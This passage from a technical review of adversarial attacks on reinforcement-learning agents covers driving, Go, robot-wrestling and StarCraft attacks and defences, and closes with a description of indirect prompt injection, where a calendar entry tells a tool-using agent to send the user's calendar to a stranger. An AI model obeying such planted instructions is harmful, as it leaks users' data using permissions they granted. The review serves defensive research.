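
It is also unclear whether the drivers received equal computation in training. Wei and colleagues do not report how many steps they trained each driver for, or how many rounds of alternating training CARRL received. CARRL's training includes a second agent and a 50-step search for every perturbation, so it used more computation than PPO or SAC even if every driver trained for the same number of steps. If Wei and colleagues did not match the methods at all, some of the baselines may have needed more training.

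CARRL's car was about 15% slower than the PPO car, which Wei and colleagues accept as more cautious driving. Slower driving could prevent collisions by itself, so a fair comparison would include ordinary drivers whose reward encourages a speed of about 11 m/s. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes a similar danger, that training a driver directly against worst-case hostile traffic can make it excessively cautious instead of teaching it to avoid accidents.

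At the two smaller perturbation sizes, the attack changed CARRL's average speed by no more than 0.13 m/s. A robust driver's speed should change this little, but so would the speed of a driver that paid little attention to other cars, because false information about them would not affect it. CARRL's perfect record without an attack makes the second explanation less likely, unless the simulated traffic leaves enough gaps for a car to get through just by keeping to a suitable speed. Wei and colleagues could check by feeding the trained driver random traffic data and counting the crashes.

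The reported sample sizes are also puzzling. Wei and colleagues describe 500 test episodes for each of five training runs, or 2,500 in total, so every average rate should be a multiple of 0.04%, but most are not. A success rate of 96.33%, for example, fits three runs of 200 episodes. Even with 600 episodes, CARRL's lead is far too large to be chance, but the claim that its results are unusually stable is harder to accept. At a perturbation size of 0.07, the runs differed by only 0.29 points, while random differences in traffic would normally produce a gap of 2 or 3. The runs may all have faced the same sequence of traffic.

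### Attacks on the finished driver

CARRL's adversary adapts to the driver throughout training, which is a strength of the method. A test of the finished driver should freeze the driver's policy and train new adversaries from scratch to find weaknesses that the training adversary missed. Wei and colleagues do not specify whether they trained a new adversary for the test or reused the one from training. Reusing it would favour CARRL, because the driver would already have practised against it.

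Even if the test adversary was newly trained, it was the same type as the training adversary, with the same reward, budget and method of computing perturbations. The every-step test also used this adversary, without the limit on strikes. Wei and colleagues did not try the expert-guided attack that members of the same group had published the year before, although it had doubled one driver's collision rate on the same manoeuvre. CARRL has not been tested against a search as large as the one Andam and colleagues used to defeat WocaR, so its 96% success rate is against one kind of attacker and may be well above the worst case.

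All of these results come from a simulator, and neither the attack nor the defence has been tried on a physical vehicle. The simulated driver receives exact numbers instead of camera images and controls only the car's acceleration. The adversary edits those numbers directly. A real attacker would need access to the car's software, or would have to make its sensors report the right false positions and speeds at the right moment. The perturbations may also be large in physical terms. Wei and colleagues do not give the scale of the inputs, but if the 200-metre sensing range corresponds to 1, a change of 0.05 shifts another car's apparent position by 10 metres.

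## Wrestling robots and Go programs: opponents whose moves are the attack

Gleave and colleagues trained opponents, which they call *adversarial policies*, to attack a fixed victim through legal moves alone. Later researchers used the same approach against Go programs far stronger than any human. All these adversaries act on every turn instead of choosing when to attack, but in Go a single mistake by the victim usually decides the game.

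### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids each try to stay standing longer than the other, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots. The victims came from earlier work and had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by *self-play*, in which agents practise against old versions of their opponents. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw, so its training didn't single out any steps as important.

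In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without contact. In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

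Strange behaviour alone does not explain these results. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, but won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attack depended on the victim seeing the adversary. They replaced the victim's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position, so the victim could not see the adversary's movements. The table shows how often the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

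| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary's posture therefore acts much like an observation attack that lasts the whole game. Nobody has shown how long the attack must last to work. Hiding the adversary for only part of each game would show whether a few moments cause most of the harm.

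The attack worked much less well in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim receives only 15 numbers about its opponent's position, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans, which gives the adversary less to manipulate. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not establish that the smaller input is the cause.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. One trained against both did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the two retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries tripped the runner by lying down in its path. Retraining had apparently stopped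 adversaries from confusing the runner at a distance, but it didn't protect the runner from this physical attack.

### A Go program that passes too soon

These robots were less capable than humans, so their weaknesses might have reflected poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was then the best publicly available Go program.

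In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players score points for their stones and for the territory they surround. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary runs its own search, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It must be able to run a copy of that network but does not need to read its weights.

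The first adversary secured one corner of the board and left stones scattered through the area KataGo controlled. Human players normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, the stones stay on the board and prevent KataGo from scoring the territory around them. KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

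This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, a version that plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by 86.

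The attack no longer worked when KataGo used a modest 32 visits of search. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule is a simple form of critical-state hardening, because it restricts one consequential action and leaves almost all other play unchanged. But it protects only against a mistake its designers already know about. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched program, the new adversary won in a different way.

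### Capturing a ring of stones

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead in one part of the board.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up in a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It occupies the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole group.

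KataGo's network badly misjudges whether such rings are safe. They are rare in normal games, so self-play gave it little practice with them.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It is still a poor Go player, and a novice on the research team beat it. An expert on the team learned the method from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, so the attack does not depend on one exact sequence of moves.

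### The move that loses the game

In one typical game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary started its inner group at move 20 and began surrounding KataGo's ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until the adversary played move 189. After that, KataGo could not recover, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

To measure this more generally, they took 25 of the adversary's wins at each of two search levels, found the last position in each game from which KataGo could have won, and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used 1,600 visits and 8.4 when it used 10 million. Six of the games at the lower level had a gap of only three moves, while none at the higher level had fewer than five. A program that searches more can see further ahead, so the adversary has to set its traps more moves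 ahead. The adversary in the second set of games had also trained for longer, against opponents that searched more, which may have taught it to prefer such traps.

More search at the decisive moment often helps. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions where it had chosen a losing one at 1,600. But in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

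Searching deeply only at critical moves would save computation, but the defender would have to recognise those moves. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. If its network rates every reasonable move as winning, the values of those moves will be nearly equal even when the choice between them decides the game. A defence that relied on the agent's own values to find critical states would then leave that decision unprotected.

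The adversary can also mistime its attack. Wang and colleagues examined ten of the adversary's losses. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it delayed and KataGo saved the stones. Some of these delays happened because the adversary's search treated KataGo as a program that doesn't search. It therefore predicted that KataGo would not defend the ring, and put off the capture. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search, it made the right move in these cases.

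Both Go adversaries play on every turn, with no limit on how often they may interfere, so their attacks are not timed in the sense of the earlier sections. The passing attack depends on the victim's last decision, and the ring attack depends on the victim failing to defend before a particular move. Both attacks need the rest of the game to set up that moment, so an adversary that made only five well-chosen moves, with ordinary play in between, would probably achieve nothing.

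### Three defences in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. The table gives the win rates of the adversaries they trained against each one.

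| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
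| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the *gift attack*, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. As with the passing attack, the victim makes one disastrous choice late in a long preparation. The gift attack became less effective when KataGo searched more.

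In the alternating training, the victim played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had practised on, but the final victim still lost to new variants of the ring attack. A human would find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the victim had to learn each one separately.

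The defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the victim. It won 81% of games at 512 search visits but only 4% at 4,096. A defence therefore needs testing at more than one level of search and against newly trained adversaries.

The third defence tested a possible explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suggested that such a network may learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against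 this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding a new one. In the alternating training, training the adversary used 18 times as much computation as training the victim. They propose finding attacks faster, so that a program can practise against many more.

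### An opponent under partial control

Counting an opponent's strikes requires a definition of its normal behaviour, since it has to make some move on every turn. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, provide one. They imagine an attacker who hijacks another agent but meets resistance. At each step, the attacker controls that agent with probability ε. Otherwise, the agent follows its ordinary policy:

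π(a|s) = (1 − ε) π_normal(a|s) + ε π_attack(a|s)

They call ε the attack budget, but it differs from Γ, the number of strikes allowed to a timed adversary. If ε is 0.05, the attacker controls about five random steps in a 100-step episode. It can hold back at a harmless step, but it can't save its control for a better one. In the earlier hypothetical episode, this attacker would take away about 3 points on average, compared with 50 for one that could choose its five steps.

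If the victim's reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, Liu and colleagues prove that the attack changes its expected return by at most:

2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005. It shows little more than that an attacker with very little control can do only limited damage.

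A smaller ε also makes the attack harder to notice. In RoboSumo, a wrestling game between many-legged robots, Liu and colleagues compared two attacks that won equally often, one with ε = 0.2 and one with full control. The attack with ε = 0.2 changed the distribution of the victim's observations much less. Stealth here means that the game looks normal overall, not that the attacker interferes at only a few steps.

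Liu and colleagues' defence addresses a weakness of alternating training, in which the adversary and victim can cycle through the same strategies without making progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a victim that learns to beat scissors by playing rock becomes vulnerable to paper, and so on indefinitely. The defence therefore has the adversary learn much faster than the victim. In the simplest version, the adversary finds its best attack on the current victim before the victim takes one small learning step. In the version that needs less computation, both learn at once, but the adversary takes much larger steps. A victim that favours rock then faces paper almost immediately, and can improve only by becoming less predictable.

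They measure a victim's weakness by its *exploitability*, the negative of its expected return against the worst attack allowed by ε. For both versions, they prove that the average exploitability during training comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest achievable. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with 1/δ and the size of the game. The guarantee covers the worst attacker at the given ε, regardless of when it strikes.

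The proof applies to policies stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state, and not to neural networks. In the less demanding version, the victim's learning rate must shrink in proportion to δ⁸ and the adversary's in proportion to δ⁴. Ignoring constants, a margin of δ = 0.1 would require the adversary's learning rate to be 10,000 times the victim's.

The experiments are more encouraging. In Kuhn poker, a card game small enough for a computer to calculate the best attack exactly, training with that calculation gave the lowest exploitability, and the version that needs less computation came close. In RoboSumo, where exact calculation is impossible, Liu and colleagues trained new adversaries against the finished victims. At ε = 0.3, 0.7 and 1, these adversaries scored lower against victims trained with their method than against victims trained with ordinary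 adversarial training or two forms of self-play. The defender must assume a value of ε during training, but a wrong guess weakened the protection only slightly.

### Finding critical states with random actions

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, use critical states to train an opponent. Their method, ARCS, first improves the adversary's reward function. GPT-4o, a language model, writes four candidate functions, and the adversary trains briefly with each. GPT-4o then picks the best one based on the training results and uses it as the starting point for four more. This process ran for four rounds.

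The second part of ARCS looks for states in which a bad action by the victim would do the most harm. Jiang and colleagues train a selector that decides, in each state, whether the victim acts normally or takes a random action. The selector learns to reduce the victim's total reward as far as possible while replacing between 20 and 40 actions. The states in which it replaces the victim's action count as critical.

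To check the selection, they compared it with replacing the same number of actions in randomly chosen states. For three of the MuJoCo games and three highway-driving tasks, the table gives the share of episodes in which the victim failed.

| Task | No replacement | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% |
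| Highway merge | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Highway exit | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Highway cut-in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Replacing the victim's actions in critical states raised the failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points in random states. Because the number and type of replacements were the same, the difference is clear evidence that the choice of moments matters. However, a random action can do far less harm than the worst one, so the selector may miss some critical states. The test also requires overriding the victim's actions, which the attacker in this paper cannot do during a real game. The attacker would therefore have to find the critical states beforehand on a copy of the victim.

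The finished adversary does not strike only in critical states. It acts at every step, and the selector merely changes its training reward:

R_total = R + 0.3 · R_critical

R is the reward that GPT-4o wrote. R_critical is zero except in critical states, where it is higher for moves that change the victim's next action a lot and its observation only a little.

This bonus raised the adversary's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 60% to 65% in Sumo Humans and from 53% to 60% on the highway merge. It also raised the success rates of two earlier methods by 4 to 8 points. These gains are much smaller than those from replacing the victim's actions directly, presumably because an opponent can only influence what the victim does. Some of the gains may come from longer training, since the adversaries received the bonus in an extra training stage. A fair control would give the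 adversaries an equally long extra stage with the same bonus in randomly chosen states.

GPT-4o's rewards made a larger difference. Without the bonus, they raised success by an average of 23 points over the win-or-lose reward that Gleave and colleagues had used. But that baseline looks weak, since it succeeded only 51% of the time in You Shall Not Pass, where Gleave and colleagues had reported 86%. Jiang and colleagues describe the new rewards as tailored to each victim's weaknesses, but the one for Sumo Humans mostly encourages good wrestling, such as staying upright, closing in and unbalancing the opponent. Hiding the adversary from the victim, as in the original experiments, would help show whether the adversary wins by confusing the victim or by wrestling better.

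## StarCraft teams: choosing when to disrupt cooperation

When several agents work as a team, an adversary can choose which agent to disrupt as well as when. Timing may matter more than it does against a single agent, because teammates can often make up for one agent's mistake. Researchers often study such attacks in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is nearby, while a scripted program controls the enemy. The team earns reward for damaging and killing enemy units, and a large bonus for winning.

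### A shared value function

During training, the learning program has access to the whole battlefield and estimates a *team value* Q_tot(s, a_1, …, a_n), the total future reward the team can expect if its n agents take actions a_1 to a_n in state s. During a battle, each agent has to decide alone, so it takes the action with the highest value according to its own estimates, Q_i.

Training must link the two kinds of value so that good individual choices add up to a good joint choice. In the simplest method, VDN, the team value is the sum of the individual values. QMIX, the method in most of the experiments below, combines them with a network that obeys one rule:

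∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

Raising one agent's value, Q_i, can therefore never lower the team's value, Q_tot, which is highest when every agent picks its own best action. The rule also helps an adversary, which can minimise Q_tot through a single agent by forcing it to take the action with the lowest Q_i while the others act as before.

### An adversary with a limited number of strikes

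Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, gave the adversary a budget of K replaced actions per episode. It overrides the agents' actions directly instead of altering their observations. If agent i chooses action a at step t but the adversary makes it take â, the limit is:

Σ_t Σ_i 1[â_{i,t} ≠ a_{i,t}] ≤ K

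The bracket equals 1 for each replaced action and 0 otherwise. At each step, the adversary sees the state and the number of strikes it has left, then picks one agent to strike or none. The agent it picks must take its lowest-valued action. The adversary uses reinforcement learning to learn whom to strike and when, and its reward is the negative of the team's reward.

Such an adversary may use up its strikes at the start of the battle. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues penalise it for departing from a reference policy that attacks with only a small probability δ at each step, divided equally among the agents. The best policy under this penalty chooses each option x (an agent to attack, or no attack) with a probability proportional to:

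p_ref(x) · e^(Q(s, x)/λ)

Here p_ref(x) is the option's probability under the reference policy, Q(s, x) is its value to the adversary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose δ is 0.05, λ is 1 and the team has five agents. The reference policy then strikes each agent with probability 0.01 and waits with probability 0.95. The adversary will favour striking a given agent over waiting only if Q is at least 4.6 points higher for the strike. In tests, adversaries trained with the penalty spread their strikes over the battle and did more damage than those trained without it.

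A team that trains against a single adversary may learn to beat only that one. Yuan and colleagues' method, ROMANCE, therefore trains the team against an archive of adversaries. It builds the archive through *evolutionary generation of attackers* (EGA), which favours new adversaries that behave differently from those already included.

They tested both on six battles, with K between 4 and 8. An ordinary QMIX team won 95% of battles without an attack, 75% under random attacks and 32% against EGA adversaries. A ROMANCE team won 96%, 83% and 83% under the same conditions, although it had never faced these EGA adversaries, which came from separate training runs. The ordinary team's win rate fell sharply as the number of strikes rose. In a battle with two stalkers and three zealots on each side, it won 59% of the time when the adversary could replace six actions, 27% with eight and 3% with 14.

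### Wolfpack: attacking the helpers

An EGA adversary strikes one agent at a time, which leaves the others free to help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that also disrupts the helpers:

1. At a chosen step, the adversary picks one agent at random and forces it to take the action that lowers the team value most.
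2. It works out which m teammates would change their behaviour most in response.
3. For the next three steps, it forces those teammates to take actions that lower the team value.

The adversary identifies the helpers by calculation, without waiting to see who reacts. It first computes the loss from the initial strike, where ã is the joint action that includes the forced one:

ΔQ_tot = Q_tot(s, a) − Q_tot(s, ã)

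It then calculates how one training update aimed at reducing this loss would change each teammate's action values:

new Q_j = old Q_j − α · ∂ΔQ_tot/∂Q_j

Here α is the learning rate. The update is hypothetical and doesn't change the teammates' real networks. The adversary converts each teammate's old and new values into probabilities with the softmax function, then measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The m teammates with the largest divergence count as the helpers.

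For example, suppose a medic has two actions, healing and moving, both valued at 1. If the update raises the value of healing to 2, the probabilities shift from 50% each to 73% and 27%, a divergence of 0.12. If another unit also has two equally valued actions and the update raises one of those values by only 0.1, the divergence is about 0.001. An adversary that can attack only one helper would choose the medic.

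Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with a battle between two teams of ten. The calculation selected four of the victim's teammates to disrupt: the medic, a unit guarding the victim, and two units shooting at the victim's attackers. With these four disrupted, the victim died. When the adversary instead attacked the four teammates closest to the victim, it left the medic and the guard free to act, and they saved the victim.

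Wolfpack assumes a powerful adversary that can override several agents at once and evaluate Q_tot, a network the team doesn't use in battle. Other attacks on teams require less. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary that controls one team member throughout and uses that member's moves to mislead the rest, without access to their networks. The attack worked in simulation and on real robot swarms, but the adversary doesn't choose when to attack.

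### Choosing when to start

To choose the starting step, the adversary estimates how much the whole four-step attack would cost the team if it began at step t:

ΔQ_WP(t) = ΔQ_tot(t) + ΔQ_tot(t+1) + ΔQ_tot(t+2) + ΔQ_tot(t+3)

Each term is the loss from one step's forced actions, assuming the team plays normally afterwards, so the sum doesn't count the same harm twice. If the values are accurate, the sum equals the total loss from the attack, apart from a small effect of discounting.

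Calculating these losses requires predictions of future states. Lee and colleagues train a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to make these predictions from recorded battles. To save computation during an attack, a second Transformer predicts the losses directly. At each step, it estimates ΔQ_WP for an attack starting now and for one starting at each of the next 19 steps. The adversary then starts immediately with probability:

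P(t) = e^(ΔQ_WP(t)/T) / Σ_l e^(ΔQ_WP(l)/T), for l = t, …, t + 19

The temperature T sets how strongly the adversary favours the worst step. Suppose the team would lose 3 points from an attack at one of the 20 steps and 1 point from an attack at any of the others. The table shows the chance of starting at each kind of step. The last column gives the chance that an adversary with only one Wolfpack attack starts it exactly at the worst step, if that step is ten steps away and the predictions don't change.

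| T | Chance of starting when at the worst step | Chance at an ordinary step | Chance of hitting a worst step ten steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 1.4% | 65% |
| 1 | 28% | 3.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 6% | 4.9% | 4% |

At a temperature of 10, the timing is almost random. Lee and colleagues used 0.5, so the adversary usually attacks at the worst moment but sometimes at another. The Wolfpack adversary becomes less likely to attack now if its model predicts a much larger loss within the next 19 steps, whereas the critical point attack strikes at the first moment that meets its threshold.

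### Wolfpack's results and the number of actions replaced

Across the six battles, an ordinary QMIX team's average win rate was 98.7% without an attack, 78.6% under random attacks, 69.6% under EGA and 39.4% under Wolfpack. Wolfpack was also the most damaging attack on teams trained with VDN and with a third method, QPLEX.

But the attacks did not have equal budgets. Lee and colleagues gave each the same number of attacked steps, whereas Yuan and colleagues had counted replaced actions. EGA replaces at most one action per step. A four-step Wolfpack attack replaces one action at the first step and up to m at each of the other three, or up to 1 + 3m in total. The table compares the two attacks on the QMIX team.

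| Units on the team | Helpers attacked (m) | Actions replaced in four steps, EGA / Wolfpack | Team's win rate, EGA | Team's win rate, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 1 | 4 / 4 | 67% | 31% |
| 3 stalkers | 1 | 4 / 4 | 72% | 84% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 2 | 4 / 7 | 54% | 40% |
| 8 marines | 3 | 4 / 10 | 71% | 11% |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 4 | 4 / 13 | 83% | 59% |
| 1 medic, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 4 | 4 / 13 | 71% | 10% |

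Wolfpack and EGA replaced equal numbers of actions in two battles. Wolfpack did far more damage than EGA in one and less in the other. Its largest advantages came in battles where it replaced at least two and a half times as many actions as EGA, so much of its overall lead may come from attacking more agents.

EGA was also weaker in these experiments than in the original ones. In the battle with two stalkers and three zealots, eight EGA strikes left the QMIX team with a 54% win rate, compared with 27% in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Wolfpack could replace up to 14 actions in that battle and left the team with a 40% win rate, whereas 14 EGA strikes had left Yuan and colleagues' team with 3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their teams separately and 14 EGA strikes take 14 steps instead of eight, but it gives reason to doubt that Wolfpack does more damage per replaced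 action.

### Planned against random timing

Lee and colleagues also tested timing on its own. They started each attack at a random step but kept the rest of the Wolfpack attack and the total number of attacks the same. Planned timing did more damage than random timing to an ordinary QMIX team in both battles they tested, eight marines and the ten-unit team with a medic. The planner therefore adds to the damage beyond the effect of the number of agents attacked, but it is hard to say how much because they plotted these results without giving the values.

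Choosing helpers by the change in their action values also did more damage than choosing the closest teammates. But the adversary should learn little from this method about which VDN teammates are best placed to help. VDN's team value is a plain sum, so the derivative in the update is the same for every teammate. Wolfpack still cut the VDN team's average win rate from 96% to 44%, so finding the right helpers is probably not essential to the attack.

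### WALL: training under the Wolfpack attack

The defence, Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for multi-agent reinforcement learning (WALL), trains a team while the Wolfpack attack disrupts it. The team still learns with QMIX or a similar method, but it also trains on battles in which several members act badly at once. In one battle, the undisturbed members of a WALL team moved in front of the victim and concentrated their fire on the enemies attacking it.

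Lee and colleagues compared WALL with five other robust training methods. Each method started with the same kind of pretrained QMIX team and trained it for another 3 million steps. The table shows average win rates over the six battles.

| Team | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Trained on random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
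| RARL (one learned adversary) | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP (several learned adversaries) | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE (penalty for changes in the policy) | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE (EGA adversaries) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL (Wolfpack) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL's 93.4% under Wolfpack is partly due to having trained against that kind of attack, although the test adversaries came from separate training runs. Its results against other attacks are more impressive. It beat ROMANCE under EGA, and it beat the team trained on random attacks when both faced such attacks. It also performed no worse without attacks, unlike many of the robust agents in the earlier robot and driving experiments.

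WALL also faced much heavier interference in training. In the ten-unit battle with a medic, it trained against up to four Wolfpack attacks per episode, or as many as 52 replaced actions. Yuan and colleagues had trained ROMANCE with a limit of eight replaced actions in that battle, and Lee and colleagues say they used the original settings for other methods. The test included only two Wolfpack attacks, half WALL's training maximum. Training ROMANCE with up to 52 replaced actions would show how much of WALL's lead comes from the amount of interference.

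### Good timing or several victims

Lee and colleagues tested whether training on well-timed attacks works better than training on randomly timed ones, which the experiments on CARRL, the driving defence, could not show. In both of the battles they used, a team trained on Wolfpack attacks with planned timing resisted Wolfpack better than one trained on the same number of attacks at random times.

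But both teams faced attacks with planned timing, which only the first team had practised against, so the result could reflect familiarity. Also testing both teams against randomly timed Wolfpack attacks would show whether practice against planned timing helps in general. WALL's strong result under random attacks suggests it might, but the team WALL beat there had not trained on Wolfpack attacks at all.

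The effect of temperature suggests that the most precisely timed attack is not the best one for training. At very low temperatures, the adversary kept attacking the same few steps, and the team became less robust to other attacks. Robustness also fell at very high temperatures, where the adversary seldom hit the critical steps. Similarly, always starting with the agent whose error would hurt the team most made the attack slightly stronger in the battle with a medic, but picking the first victim at random trained a more robust team. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of attacks.

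Separate tests varied the number of helpers while keeping the planned timing, to measure the effect of attacking several agents together. Training with one helper produced a less robust team than training with three in the eight-marine battle or four in the ten-unit battle. With four helpers in the eight-marine battle, the attack was so severe that the team learned poorly. Changing the number of helpers also changed the number of replaced actions, so these tests don't show whether the benefit came from disrupting several agents together or from more interference overall.

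The ROMANCE results also suggest that good timing is not enough. Its adversaries learn when to attack, but only attack one agent at a time. Against Wolfpack, the ROMANCE team won 59.1% of battles, slightly fewer than the 63.5% won by the team trained on random attacks.

### A team trained without choosing the moment

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, introduces IBAL, a defence that trains a team against an attack that does not choose critical moments. At the start of each episode, the adversary randomly divides the team into two groups. It then hides each group from the other by setting parts of their observations to zero. At each step, with some probability, it also forces the smaller group to take the actions least related to what the other group is doing.

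WALL often performed well against Wolfpack in these tests, but its win rate fell sharply under the new attack. IBAL resisted the new attack and also did well against EGA and Wolfpack. When one randomly chosen unit was disabled, IBAL still won 88% of the eight-marine battles, while most other methods did much worse.

Lee, Kang and colleagues also identify a possible weakness in attacks that minimise action values. QMIX's rule for combining values can make its estimates unreliable for actions the team would not normally take, and these attacks often made units move back and forth instead of acting in consistently harmful ways. Wolfpack's planner adds up such estimates, so it may pick the wrong moments as the most damaging to attack.

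IBAL and WALL differ in both what they attack and when, so IBAL's success does not show how much timing matters. But that success is evidence that a team can learn to withstand well-timed attacks without training on them.

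## Tool-using language agents: planted instructions met early or late

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the loop in which a tool-using language agent works. The agent receives its developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may look up documents and reason in writing about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool, such as an email search or a bank transfer, and supplies the details. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result, called an observation, to the agent's *context*, the text the language model uses at the next step. The loop repeats until the agent finishes.

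Indirect prompt injection reaches an agent through its observations. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source should only supply information and has no authority to direct the agent. The attack works when the agent follows instructions in that material. For example, a user may ask which meetings are coming up, and a calendar entry may contain a request to send the whole calendar to a stranger. The adversary needs no password because the agent's messages and tool calls use permissions it already has, as *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) points out.

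An adversary who plants text in advance cannot wait for the right moment to attack. The agent reads the text whenever its task leads it there, so the adversary can influence the timing only by choosing where to put the text.

### Reading an instruction and acting on it

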